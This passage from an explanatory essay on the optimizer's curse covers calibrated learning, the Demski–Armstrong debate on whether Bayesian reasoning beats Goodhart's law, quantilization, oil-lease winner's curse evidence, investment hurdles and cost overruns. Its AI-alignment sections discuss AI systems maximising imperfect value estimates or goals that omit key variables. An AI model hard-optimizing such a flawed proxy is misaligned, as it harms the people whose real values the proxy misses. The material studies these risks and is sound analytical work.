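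The guarantee is that, at some distant date, the forecaster's past forecasts will agree with the past weather. Foster and Vohra stress that this does not show whether future forecasts will be any good.

Demski's example of calibrated learning that isn't Bayesian is logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats these probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. This leads to calibration, because if statements priced at 30 cents on the dollar kept turning out true 40% of the time, a simple program could make unlimited profits by buying them all.

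The method assumes that an efficient program could spot the bias and that the answers arrive soon enough to bet on, but it doesn't assume that any trader has the right theory. When answers come late, it guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero, and the average may drift away in between. There is also no useful limit on how long the learning takes.

### Whether an overestimate does any harm

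One reader of Demski's post asked why an inflated score matters if the option with the highest score is still the best one. The objection holds for a single choice among equally noisy estimates, because calibration doesn't change their order.

Demski replied that a correction learned from experience can change how the options rank. Suppose that options scoring above 0.99 are worth 0.5 on average, while lower scores are accurate. Someone who takes the highest-scoring option gets 0.5 on average. Someone who has learned to mark those scores down takes an option scoring about 0.989 and gets nearly twice as much. A rule like "distrust scores above 0.99" is about the reasoner's own estimates, and Demski thinks it is hard to express as an ordinary hypothesis about the world. He gives this as a reason why calibrated learning may not be Bayesian.

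Another commenter pointed to decisions that come before the choice, such as whether an AI should pay to keep a group of options available. Suppose an AI has three projects whose true values and estimation errors both have a spread of 1, and keeping them open costs 0.9. The highest of the three estimates averages 1.20, so paying looks like a gain of 0.30. But the project with that estimate is worth 0.60 on average, so paying is a loss of 0.30. The AI would pick the right project given its evidence, but it should not have paid to keep the three open.

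### Too few cases at the top

Demski concedes that calibrated learning is seriously limited because it can guarantee only that a learner will "eventually calibrate", or do so at some rate. Extreme scores that the learner has rarely seen remain a concern.

Overestimates are hard to detect among options with high scores. Suppose that outcomes vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that options with a certain score are overestimated by 0.1. The average of n outcomes has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so the overestimate equals two standard errors when there are 100 cases with similar scores. Detecting an overestimate of 0.05 by the same standard takes 400 cases. If scores follow a standard bell curve, even 100 cases with similar scores become very hard to find as scores rise.

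| Score above | Share of options | Options needed for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 630 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4,400 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 74,000 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 3.2 million |

The best of 1,000 options usually scores above 3, but on average only one or two score that high. The learner therefore has almost no evidence about the option it will choose, even though it has plenty about options it would never choose.

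Pooling the high scores gives a correction that is right on average but can be wrong for individual options. Suppose options are worth half their score on average. Those scoring above 2 have an average score of 2.37 and an average value of 1.19, so a learner who treats them as one group will subtract 1.19 from each. An option that scores 4 then gets a corrected value of 2.81 when it should get 2. The learner could instead assume that the overestimate keeps growing in proportion to the score. That is true in this example, but in general it is another hypothesis about cases nobody has seen, and extremal Goodhart occurs when such a hypothesis fails.

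Better algorithms can't remove the limit. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that for the usual randomised methods, a calibration error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T forecasts is the best possible in general, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts. That error is measured over all scores together, so a large error at a rare score barely affects it. In Foster and Vohra's calibration score, for example, a forecast that is off by 0.5 but comes up once in 1,000 days adds only 0.00025. If that forecast were the highest score, someone who always acts on the highest score would face the full 0.5 error every time.

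A company that makes the same kind of choice hundreds of times can record how the options it picked turned out, but no such record exists for a single, very large decision. Demski mentions another kind of learning, "knows what it knows", in which a system declines to give an estimate when it has too little evidence. This avoids false confidence but leaves the chooser without an estimate for the most promising options.

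### Armstrong's replies

Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realizability, and made three points in reply to *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*

- He defines what people want as the output of a procedure applied to observations of them. The right answer is then among the hypotheses by definition, provided that the set is large enough.
- The AI doesn't have to foresee every problem. It needs values that will recognise a problem as one when it turns up.
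- The true goal needs a weight above one half only if losses on it are modest. If neglecting it scores −10 instead of 0, the plan that looked best at 0.6 has an expected score of −3.4, and the AI rejects it.

The third point seems right, but it works by adding a fact about human values, namely that losing something essential is very bad. Armstrong himself says that this kind of information has to be included. His first point shifts the assumption to the procedure, which will have the wrong answer built in if it misreads people. Demski was not persuaded by the first point, though he said he might not have fully absorbed it. He preferred to look for methods that work when no hypothesis is exactly right, partly because he doubts that humans have an exact utility function to find. By this stage their views were similar. Armstrong wrote that they agreed extra information about uncertainty makes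 Goodhart problems milder, and that it was unclear whether it could remove them.

His later posts state the condition more precisely. *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) suggests that people fear the results of maximising because they know, if only implicitly, that they have left out something important. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong accepts that the problem always remains if the AI's goal omits a key variable. An AI whose target mentions only world GDP and human survival will not care about happiness, however it weighs the two. But if the list of variables is complete and each is of the right type, he argues, getting their relative weights somewhat wrong does little damage. This condition is weaker than requiring an exactly true hypothesis, but a complete list of what people value is still a demanding requirement.

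He also argues against maximising the worst case instead of the average. He says that anyone with a good reason to expect the cautious rule to do better can build that reason into the probabilities and get the benefit without the rule's drawbacks. This argument is strong when someone can state the reason, but weaker when they are cautious because they suspect an error they can't identify.

### Errors in the correction

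In 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, confirmed in *AISC team report* that an agent with ideal beliefs about its errors should maximise expected value. In some of their examples, this meant passing over the options with the highest estimates. When the noise varied a great deal between options and the agent couldn't tell which were noisy, options with moderate estimates were worth more on average than those with extreme ones.

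A real agent only approximates the ideal beliefs, and the team concluded that Goodhart's law therefore applies to the corrected estimates too. The agent maximises an estimate of the corrected value, so it favours options for which the correction is too weak. Modelling the errors in the correction would produce a new estimate with its own errors. The team hoped that the first round of Bayesian reasoning would reduce the problem somewhat, but suspected that further rounds would not help.

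Their simulations don't measure how much the first round helps, but the charity example gives an idea. An evaluator who assumed errors of 150 lives for the speculative programmes, when the real figure was 200, still cut the average overestimate of the best one from 310 lives to 41. A prior that is moderately wrong in an ordinary way leaves moderate disappointment. Demski was worried about priors that omit something entirely.

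For those cases, both Demski and the AISC team looked to methods that optimise less hard. The best known is quantilization, proposed by Jessica Taylor. The chooser draws options from a source they trust, keeps the top fraction f by estimate, and picks one of those at random rather than taking the highest. If the estimates for options from that source are off by c on average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high by at most c/f on average, because at worst all of the error is in the top fraction. If c is 0.1, the estimate for a random pick from the top 10% is too high by at most 1 on average, and for one from the top 1% by at most 10.

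The bound depends on an average over ordinary options, so it doesn't require a hundred precedents for the options with the highest estimates. But Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted source would come from and how to estimate c. The AISC team had not finished testing such methods when it published its report.

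## Oil lease auctions: estimates that are calibrated until they win

Even with a correct prior and a calibrated estimate, a company can be disappointed on average by the leases it wins at auction, because it tends to win when its rivals' estimates, which it can't see, are lower than its own.

The US government sells offshore drilling rights by sealed bids. Each company bids without seeing the other bids, and the highest bidder gets the tract and pays what it bid. Economists call an auction "common value" if the prize is worth the same to every bidder and only their estimates of it differ. An oil lease auction comes close, since the amount of oil under a tract doesn't depend on who drills.

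Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, described the problem in 1971 in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*. Oil companies were earning less from the Gulf of Mexico than they had intended. Excluding the years before 1950, when land was much cheaper, the engineers put the return below a local credit union's. They argued that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued, so even if its estimates are right on average across all the tracts it bids on, they tend to be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* later supported this argument with a mathematical model and showed that it holds much more generally.

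Thaler (1988) summarises their data in *The Winner's Curse*. The highest serious bid for a tract was commonly five to ten times the lowest, and sometimes 100 times. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26%. These figures show how widely the companies disagreed, but not that the winners overpaid. Some low bids may have come from companies hoping nobody else would bid.

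The engineers advised companies to bid well below their estimates, and even lower when an estimate was uncertain, when rivals knew more, or when there were many rivals. They wrote that a company might feel fine about beating two or three others but should feel ill after beating 50. If every company bids 30% below its estimate, the company with the highest estimate still wins the tract but pays less for it.

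Capen told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that the team set its bids by simulating many random auctions. He considered the method proven because it predicted reasonably well how many leases the company would buy and how much it would spend. This accuracy is evidence that the team understood its rivals' bids, but it doesn't show that the tracts were worth what the company paid.

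Thaler points out that "winner's curse" can mean either that the winner loses money or that the prize is worth less than the winner estimated. Only the second is disappointment in the sense used so far. A company that bids far below its estimate can be disappointed and still make a profit.

### A two-company example

Suppose two companies bid for a tract. Each has a private survey that gives it a signal, a number between 0 and 1. All values are equally likely, and the two signals are independent. The tract is worth the average of the two signals. A company with signal s knows only that its rival's signal averages 1/2, so it estimates the tract's value as

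(s + 1/2) / 2 = s/2 + 1/4

This estimate is calibrated, so no correction based on s alone can improve it.

If both companies bid their estimates, the one with the higher signal wins. The losing signal then lies somewhere between 0 and s, so it averages s/2 instead of 1/2. The tract is worth, on average,

(s + s/2) / 2 = 3s/4

| Company's signal | Calibrated estimate | Average true value if it wins | Average true value if it loses |
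|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

A company with a signal of 0.8 wins 80% of the time. The tract is worth 0.60 on average when it wins and 0.85 when it loses, which gives a weighted average of 0.65. The company's estimate of 0.65 is therefore right across wins and losses together, but the company pays only for the tracts it wins, which are worth 0.60 on average.

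The higher of two signals averages 2/3, so the winner's estimate averages 7/12. The tract is worth 1/2 on average, since one of the companies wins every tract. The average disappointment is therefore 1/12, which is also the average loss for a winner that bid its full estimate.

### Estimating as if one's signal were the highest

Each company can correct for this by estimating the tract's value as if its own signal were the highest. With a signal of 0.8, it should value the tract at 0.60 instead of 0.65. The company doesn't need to know its rival's signal, only what winning would imply about that signal. The new estimate is too low by 1/4 on average for the tracts the company loses, but this error costs it nothing because it doesn't buy them.

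A company that bids this corrected value will break even on average, so it has to bid less to make a profit. In this example, bidding half the signal is an equilibrium, meaning that if both companies do it, neither can gain by changing its strategy. The winner then pays 1/3 on average for a tract worth 1/2.

With n companies and a tract worth the average of all n signals, the calibrated estimate is s/n + (n − 1)/2n. If s is the highest signal, the others average s/2, and the tract is worth s(n + 1)/2n. The highest signal averages n/(n + 1), which makes the average disappointment

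(n − 1) / (2n(n + 1))

This is 1/12 for two or three companies and falls with more, which seems to contradict the engineers' warning about large numbers of rivals. It falls because each company's signal determines only 1/n of the tract's value. With many companies, every calibrated estimate is close to 1/2, and even the highest can't be far wrong.

Real surveys are more like separate measurements of one fixed quantity. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) reviews experiments that work this way. The true value is random, and each bidder gets a signal drawn evenly from a range around it, such as $12 either way. For a bidder with a signal of $100, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between $88 and $112, so an estimate of $100 is calibrated, except near the ends of the range of possible values. But if $100 is the highest of n signals, the true value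 is on average $12 × (n − 1)/(n + 1) below $100.

| Number of bidders | Average disappointment when the value is the average of the signals | Average disappointment when each signal is within $12 of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 | $4.00 |
| 4 | 0.075 | $7.20 |
| 7 | 0.054 | $9.00 |
| 10 | 0.041 | $9.82 |

In equilibrium, a bidder with a signal of $100 bids about $88, regardless of the number of rivals. With seven bidders, $9 of that $12 reduction is needed to break even on average, and the remaining $3 is the expected profit.

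### Calibration depends on the information used

An estimate is calibrated relative to some body of information. In the two-company example, s/2 + 1/4 is the right average for someone who knows only s, but not for someone who also knows that the rival's signal is lower. Winning reveals this, but only after the company has committed to a price.

A single chooser can run into the same problem, like the firm whose three oil ventures all depended on one oil price. Suppose a company must choose between two neighbouring tracts with the same geology, each worth the average of two survey signals. A separate team surveys each tract and estimates its value from that survey alone. The company picks the tract with the higher estimate, expects 7/12 on average and gets 1/2, just as in the auction. But the company can read both surveys together, while a bidder can't see its rivals' surveys and has to work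 out what winning would imply about the tract's value.

The problem disappears if the tracts are independent. Suppose each tract is worth the average of its own survey signal and an unknown number between 0 and 1 that affects only that tract. The calibrated estimates are again s/2 + 1/4, and the higher one again averages 7/12. But now the chosen tract is also worth 7/12 on average, because the other tract's signal contains no information about the chosen tract's value.

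### Bidders in the laboratory

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, auctioned jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8, to business students. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the winners lost about $2 on average even though students typically underestimated the prize. Kagel and Levin note that a few very high bids strongly affected the average winning bid, and that the students didn't learn the results of one auction before bidding in the next.

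In their own experiments, bidders saw the results after every auction and had losses deducted from a cash balance. The table compares their profits with what they would have earned in equilibrium. The signal ranges differed between experiments, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Bidders | Average profit per auction | Equilibrium profit |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
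| Some experience, 3–4 bidders | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Some experience, 6–7 bidders | −$0.54 | $4.82 |
| Very experienced, 4 bidders | $3.37 | $6.77 |
| Very experienced, 7 bidders | $0.76 | $3.86 |

Among inexperienced bidders, 82% of the highest bids exceeded the prize's expected value given the highest signal, and 41% of the participants went bankrupt. Experience reduced the losses, but bidders who had learned to make money against two or three rivals lost money against five or six. They bid more when they faced more rivals, although the highest estimate tends to be further above the true value in a larger group. The most experienced bidders avoided losses even in groups of seven, but they earned much less than the equilibrium profit. Some of the improvement may come from poor bidders dropping out.

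In theory, announcing the lowest signal should raise the seller's revenue by reassuring cautious bidders. It did so in small groups, but in groups of six or seven it lowered revenue by $1.79 per auction, apparently because the most optimistic bidders learned from it that they had overestimated the prize.

The economists Hansen and Lott objected that overbidding might be rational for participants who could lose no more than their cash balance. Kagel and Levin replied that almost all the balances were large enough to make overbidding unprofitable. If Hansen and Lott were right, participants would also overbid more in small groups, where a high bid is more likely to win, but Kagel and Levin found the opposite. Other researchers still found a winner's curse when participants had to work off their debts by photocopying and running errands.

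In *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022), participants overbid when they were uncertain about the value of a prize, but not in a strategically equivalent auction where they were uncertain about a probability. The difference came from their estimates of the prize's worth, not from how they bid once they had an estimate.

In *An experimental study of a continuous Japanese-English auction for the wallet game*, Georgalos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) auctioned a prize equal to the sum of two signals, almost as in the two-company example. Each of two players received a wallet that was equally likely to contain 30 or 80 tokens. They bid for the contents of both wallets, and the price rose until one player dropped out. A player with 30 tokens who ignores what winning implies will add the other wallet's average of 55 and value the two at 85. In equilibrium, a player with 30 tokens drops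 out at 60, because a rival who drops out by then also has only 30.

When both players had 30 tokens, the price averaged 82, and 84% of the winners lost money. Across all 480 auctions, 31% of winners lost money, and the players showed no sign of learning over 20 rounds. Some players avoided the mistake, though. More individual bids fitted the equilibrium strategy than the simple expected value, although a bid could fit both.

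### The dispute over the oil companies' returns

Students risking a few dollars may bid differently from oil companies risking millions. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen (1983), whose results Thaler reports, examined 1,223 Gulf leases that the government sold between 1954 and 1969. They found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value, with future income discounted at 12.5% a year. Sixty-two percent of the leases were dry, and only 22% were profitable.

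Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) analysed the same sales with a discount rate of 5% after inflation and concluded that the companies had made money. But they also calculated what each company would have earned if it had multiplied all its bids by a single number while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Of 18 companies or groups, 12 would have earned more by bidding less. The median of the best multipliers was 0.68, and Texaco's was 0.15.

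They also found that on tracts with seven or more bidders, the winners lost money on average. Most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so they thought companies might have allowed correctly for the usual number of rivals and then overpaid when more turned up. They preferred this explanation to the winner's curse, which could also account for the losses.

Some economists doubted the engineers' story, since it requires large companies to repeat an expensive mistake. Kagel and Levin mention the simpler possibility that oil companies complained about the winner's curse to persuade rivals to bid less. Thaler notes that Atlantic Richfield had a reason to publish. A company that understands the curse and cuts its bids alone will win very few tracts, but it can profit if its rivals cut theirs too.

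### What the lease records show

In *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) studied bids made between 1954 and 1970 on 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana. They used each tract's drilling costs and its production up to 1991 to calculate what it turned out to be worth.

To infer the signals from the bids, they assumed that the signals were calibrated. An earlier model had assumed unbiased signals, which they considered less plausible for tracts that were worth either a great deal or nothing, and many tracts were worth nothing.

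They measured the winner's curse by comparing all the tracts that received a bid of a given size with the tracts where a bid of that size won. The tracts won were worth less, by an average of $2.7 million (in 1982 dollars) where six or fewer large companies were likely to bid and $6.1 million where more were. This is the gap between an estimate based only on a company's own signal and one that also takes into account that the company's bid won.

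The companies seem to have known about the winner's curse. Their winning bids averaged $6.2 million for tracts that earned $10.5 million after drilling costs and royalties, though they also had to pay for surveys. Profits were about the same on tracts with many likely rivals as on tracts with few, whereas companies that ignored the curse should have done worse with many. Hendricks and colleagues also directly tested a model in which companies estimated a tract's value from their own signal alone and ignored what winning implied, and they rejected it for both groups of tracts.

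The companies did not bid perfectly. On tracts with six or fewer likely bidders, their larger bids were too high for equilibrium, which suggests that they overestimated those tracts. In the laboratory, by contrast, larger groups did worse. Unlike the other large companies, Texaco bid more than the average value of the tracts on which it made such bids, even before allowing for the effect of winning.

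The calculated tract values may be too high, which would make the companies' bids look better than they were. The calculation uses oil prices at the time of each sale, but the much higher prices after 1973 probably led companies to extract more oil than they had expected when they bid. Even so, the rejection of the simple model makes it hard to argue that most large companies were unaware of the winner's curse.

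### Whether bidders learn

Thaler and Imas (2025), in *The Winner's Curse*, an updated edition of Thaler's 1992 book, call the curse common and robust in both experiments and the field. They reran the main experiments online and report that the book's conclusions have held up. The new results support the laboratory findings, but they don't show that experienced companies keep making the mistake. The lease records suggest that most of them allowed for it.

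People seem to learn rules for familiar situations more easily than the principle behind them. When Kagel, Levin and a colleague tested managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, the managers did no better than students. Kagel and Levin think such managers survive in business by using rules of thumb that didn't apply to the experiment. For instance, a standard markup for unexpected costs can protect a firm whose managers have never thought about what winning implies.

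Oil companies also learn more slowly than laboratory bidders, who see the true value after every auction. A lease gives the winner five years to explore, and the staff who set the bid may have left by the time anyone knows what the tract was worth. The people making the estimates can also undo the correction. A geologist at a major oil company told one of the reviewers that its bidding department had cut bids so far below the estimates that the company won very few auctions, so the geologists, who wanted to drill, raised their estimates.

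## Investment projects: calibrating only on the projects that were chosen

A firm can compare its past estimates with actual earnings only for the projects it carried out, because it seldom learns what a rejected project would have earned. In *Naive calibration*, Antler and Bachi (2026) imagine a manager who finds that past estimates were 10% too high on average. The natural response is to take 10% off the next estimate. This can make forecasts right on average for the chosen projects and still lead the firm to turn down good projects.

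### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting means adjusting a new estimate by the average error in similar past projects. It draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people underestimate costs and delays because they pay too little attention to how similar projects turned out.

Britain's Department for Transport hired Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, to design a version for its own appraisals. He set it out in *Procedures for dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004). Under the department's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (May 2024), an appraiser identifies the type of project and the stage of planning, adds a standard percentage to the estimated investment cost, and then tests how other percentages would change the result.

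| Type of project | First business case | Second business case | Final business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| Stations and other buildings | 70% | 48% | 44% |

A road with an early estimate of £100 million therefore enters the economic appraisal at £146 million. The percentages come from Oxford Global Projects' 2020 report, *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) reviewed that report in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*. They counted 7,043 projects in its data, only 6% of them British, and found the analysis rigorous on the whole.

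The uplift depends on a project's type and stage, but not on whether its estimate is unusually low. The data on final costs also come only from projects that somebody decided to build.

### A firm that subtracts its average error

In Antler and Bachi's main example, a project's revenue, v, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. With probability p, the estimate x is exact. Otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the revenue. Each project costs c, which is less than 0.5.

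The firm doesn't know how its estimates arise. It subtracts the average past overestimate, b, from each new estimate and goes ahead if the result covers the cost, c. It therefore carries out every project with an estimate of at least c + b.

1. The estimates of these projects are spread evenly between c + b and 1, so they average (1 + c + b)/2.
2. A share p of the estimates are exact, and those projects earn (1 + c + b)/2 on average. The others earn 1/2 on average. Average revenue is therefore p(1 + c + b)/2 + (1 − p)/2.
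3. Subtracting this from the average estimate leaves an average overestimate of (1 − p)(c + b)/2.
4. The firm stops changing its correction once b equals this average. Solving b = (1 − p)(c + b)/2 gives b = c(1 − p)/(1 + p).

If a project costs 0.4 and half the estimates are exact, b is 0.133 and the firm requires an estimate of at least 0.533. A firm that knew the true relation would predict a revenue of px + (1 − p)/2, which here is 0.5x + 0.25. That prediction covers the cost for any estimate of 0.30 or more.

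| Rule | Lowest estimate accepted | Share of proposals accepted | Predicted revenue of chosen projects | Actual revenue of chosen projects | Profit per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the estimate | 0.40 | 60% | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.120 |
| Subtract the average error | 0.533 | 47% | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.109 |
| Use the true relation | 0.30 | 70% | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.1225 |

Subtracting the average error removes the disappointment, but the firm makes less money than if it had believed its raw estimates. It turns down every project with an estimate between 0.30 and 0.533, almost a quarter of the proposals. These projects would have earned 0.458 on average and cost 0.4 each.

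### Why a single correction fails

Calibration requires the right average revenue for each estimate, and one number can't provide that here.

| Estimate | Firm's prediction | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.167 | 0.400 |
| 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.517 |
| 0.767 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| 1.00 | 0.867 | 0.750 |

The highest estimates are 0.25 too high, while an estimate of 0.30 is 0.10 too low. The firm's decision depends on projects near its cutoff, but the firm calculates its correction by averaging over all the projects above the cutoff, where overestimates are larger.

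The firm's own decisions then make the problem worse. If it starts by believing its estimates, it accepts every project estimated at 0.40 or more and finds an average overestimate of 0.10. It therefore raises the cutoff to 0.50. The projects it now accepts have an average overestimate of 0.125, so it raises the cutoff again. Records from better managers would help only partly. If past managers had all used the correct cutoff of 0.30, a new manager would still find an average overestimate of 0.075 in their records and set the cutoff at 0.475.

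Antler and Bachi prove that if a firm recalculates its correction as results come in, the correction will converge with probability one, provided that revenues and estimates have a limited range. More data therefore won't fix the problem. Percentage corrections, as used in transport appraisal, have a similar effect. With this kind of correction, the firm in the example would end up cutting every estimate by 16% and requiring at least 0.477.

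Subtracting the average error can be better than doing nothing. It is worse in the example because the average proposal earns 0.5 and costs 0.4, so a firm that believes its estimates is already too strict, and the subtraction makes it stricter. Antler and Bachi also consider projects that cost 1, where revenues and errors are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average project then loses money. The right cutoff is 2, but a firm that believed its estimates would use 1 and lose money. Subtracting the average error leads to a cutoff of about 2.56 (the paper gives 2.34, which doesn't satisfy its own condition). That is too strict, but the firm still makes about four-fifths of the best possible profit.

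### What a fitted relation repairs

The firm could instead fit a line relating revenue to the estimate. In the first example it would find 0.5x + 0.25, even though its records contain only chosen projects. It chose them by their estimates alone, so at any estimate above the cutoff it has outcomes for every project. If it extended the line below the cutoff, it would conclude that it should accept projects with estimates of 0.30 or more.

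But the extension is a guess about projects the firm has never tried. Antler and Bachi show that if the true relation is a curve that flattens out at low estimates, a straight line fitted above the cutoff gives predictions that are too low for projects below it, and the firm stays too strict. If the curve instead steepens at low estimates, the line predicts too much and the firm becomes too lenient.

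Missing information can also mislead the firm about projects it did carry out. Suppose managers sometimes approved a project with a low estimate because they knew something good about it that they didn't write down. The results of those projects would make projects with low estimates look more promising than they usually are.

If the firm hasn't kept the estimates, it may err in the opposite direction. Antler and Bachi contrast their result with a 2018 model by Philippe Jehiel, in which an entrepreneur knows only what past projects earned and forms a new impression of each one. A completed project that looks mediocre now must have looked good to whoever approved it, so it probably did better than most mediocre-looking proposals would. The entrepreneur therefore overestimates such proposals and accepts too many.

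The firm can learn about the projects below its cutoff only by carrying some of them out. It forecasts that a project with an estimate of 0.30 would lose 0.233, but such projects actually break even on average.

### Giving up on options that began badly

The same difficulty affects anyone who learns by trial and error. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes it as the hot stove effect, in which people and organisations that repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are. Because they avoid those options, they don't get the results that would correct the underestimate, whereas they discover an overestimate by continuing to choose the option.

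Suppose an option yields +1 or −1 with equal chances, so it is worth 0 on average. People try it once, and only those who got +1 try it once more. Half of them end up with a single result of −1. A quarter have two good results, averaging 1, and a quarter have one of each, averaging 0. If each person values the option at the average of their own results, the mean estimate across everyone is −0.25, although every result was a fair draw.

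Denrell and March find that this kind of learning is biased against both risky and new options. Learning more slowly or remembering less reliably reduces the bias but also makes people stay longer with options that really are bad. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who choose an apparently inferior option less often but don't give it up entirely.

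An investing firm can get stuck in the same way. If the firm in Antler and Bachi's first example starts with no records and its first project falls short by more than 0.6, its cutoff rises above 1. No estimate can reach that, so the firm never invests again and never collects the results that would correct its view. About one firm in 15 would get stuck this way on its first project. A single bad result has little effect on a firm with a long record, but its cutoff is still too high, at 0.533.

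### More bidders and higher hurdles

Antler and Bachi also apply their model to auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Unlike an oil tract, the object has a separate value for each bidder, so the winner can learn nothing about its value to them from rivals' estimates. Each bidder should therefore bid the object's average value given their own estimate.

Instead, each bidder subtracts the average overestimate from past wins. With more rivals, an estimate has to be higher to win, so the overestimates in the bidder's records are larger. If half the estimates are exact, as in the firm's case, each bidder subtracts 0.083 when there are two bidders, 0.167 when there are five and 0.205 when there are ten. The object still goes to the bidder with the highest estimate, but the seller earns less on average than if the bidders had used the true relation.

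The model may also help explain why firms demand returns from new projects far above their cost of capital. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, quotes a complaint in the *Harvard Business Review* about companies that required pre-tax returns of 30% or more while earning less than 20%. He also reports a survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 firms, in which 80% said revenue forecasts for proposed projects were too high. Most agreed that the people who evaluate forecasts adjust them for optimism.

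High hurdles aren't necessarily a mistake, however. Rasmusen shows that a firm whose current methods are better than the average new idea should be wary of new ideas that look only slightly better. For bell curves, the shrinkage formula gives the lowest estimate it should accept:

cutoff = current value + (s²/t²) × (current value − average value of new ideas)

Here, s is the spread of the errors and t is the spread of the new ideas' true values. If the current method is worth 100, the average new idea is worth 90, and the two spreads are equal, a new idea needs an estimate of 110.

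The two explanations predict different returns for projects that only just clear the hurdle. If Rasmusen is right, these projects should barely pay for themselves. In Antler and Bachi's example, they earn 0.517 on average at a cost of 0.4. A firm could check which prediction holds in its own records, because it has carried those projects out.

### Cost overruns: selection or deception

Cost overruns of 50% are common in large public projects, and overruns above 100% are not uncommon, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009). Flyvbjerg blames psychological optimism and, above all, promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval. He argues that honest mistakes would include overestimates as well as underestimates, so "we would expect a less biased distribution of errors in forecasts around zero".

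That would be true of all proposals taken together, but not of the chosen ones. Rasmusen credits Brown's *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates* (1974), among others, with making this point about company investments decades earlier.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, tested whether selection could produce overruns as large as those in real projects. They took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's national investment plan and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They then added random errors averaging zero and picked the 100 projects with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratios. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than estimated. When it was 50%, the overrun was about 30%. When they chose only one project in ten and the standard deviation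 was 40%, the overrun was almost 40%. These overruns are within the range of average overruns in 21 earlier studies, which was 0% to 50%.

So selection alone could account for overruns of the usual size, but the simulation can't show that it does. Eliasson and Fosgerau chose the size of the errors, because nobody has final costs for the rejected projects. They accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception, and claim only that overruns don't prove it. They also reject Flyvbjerg's conclusion that such poor forecasts make cost–benefit analysis misleading, because in their simulations choosing by the noisy ratios gave much better projects than choosing at random.

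*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) later followed 292 Swedish projects through successive national plans. Estimated costs rose by 28% on average between early and late planning, but by only 7% from the decision to start building to completion. The most common change during planning was close to zero, and a minority of projects with enormous increases pulled up the average. Sweden very rarely drops a project once it is in the plan, so the effective choice happens early, when estimates are roughest. The effect of selection would be largest at that stage, but choosing early also gives promoters a reason to submit a low first figure.

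A standard uplift corrects all the estimates if promoters understate every cost by the same percentage, but if the overruns come from selection, it is too large for some projects and too small for others. Antler and Bachi warn that it may then lead governments to reject projects that would benefit society. Selection receives little attention in official guidance. The Department for Transport attributes overruns to optimism, organisations' interests and strategic behaviour, and De Reyck and colleagues name optimism and misrepresentation.

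Selection and deception can also occur together. Suppose promoters add 0.1 to every estimate in Antler and Bachi's first example. The firm will subtract 0.233 instead of 0.133. This cancels the exaggeration, but the firm will still reject the same good projects as before. A firm that believed the inflated estimates would accept every project whose original estimate was 0.30 or more. By luck, these are exactly the right projects to accept, but on average they would turn out worse than the firm expected.

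Fewer overruns therefore do not prove that better projects were chosen. Eliasson cites a 2021 study by Park, which found that reference class forecasting had reduced cost overruns in Britain. He considers that worthwhile, but thinks committing to the wrong projects too early does more harm. If a budget pays for a fixed number of projects, uplifts can improve the choice only if some classes of project need larger uplifts than others, as the department's percentages for roads and buildings assume.

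## Refugee placement: a calibrated model that promises gains that do not exist

An agency that resettles refugees can see whether each person found work in the city where it sent them, but not whether they would have found work elsewhere. To compare placements, it has to predict the missing outcomes.

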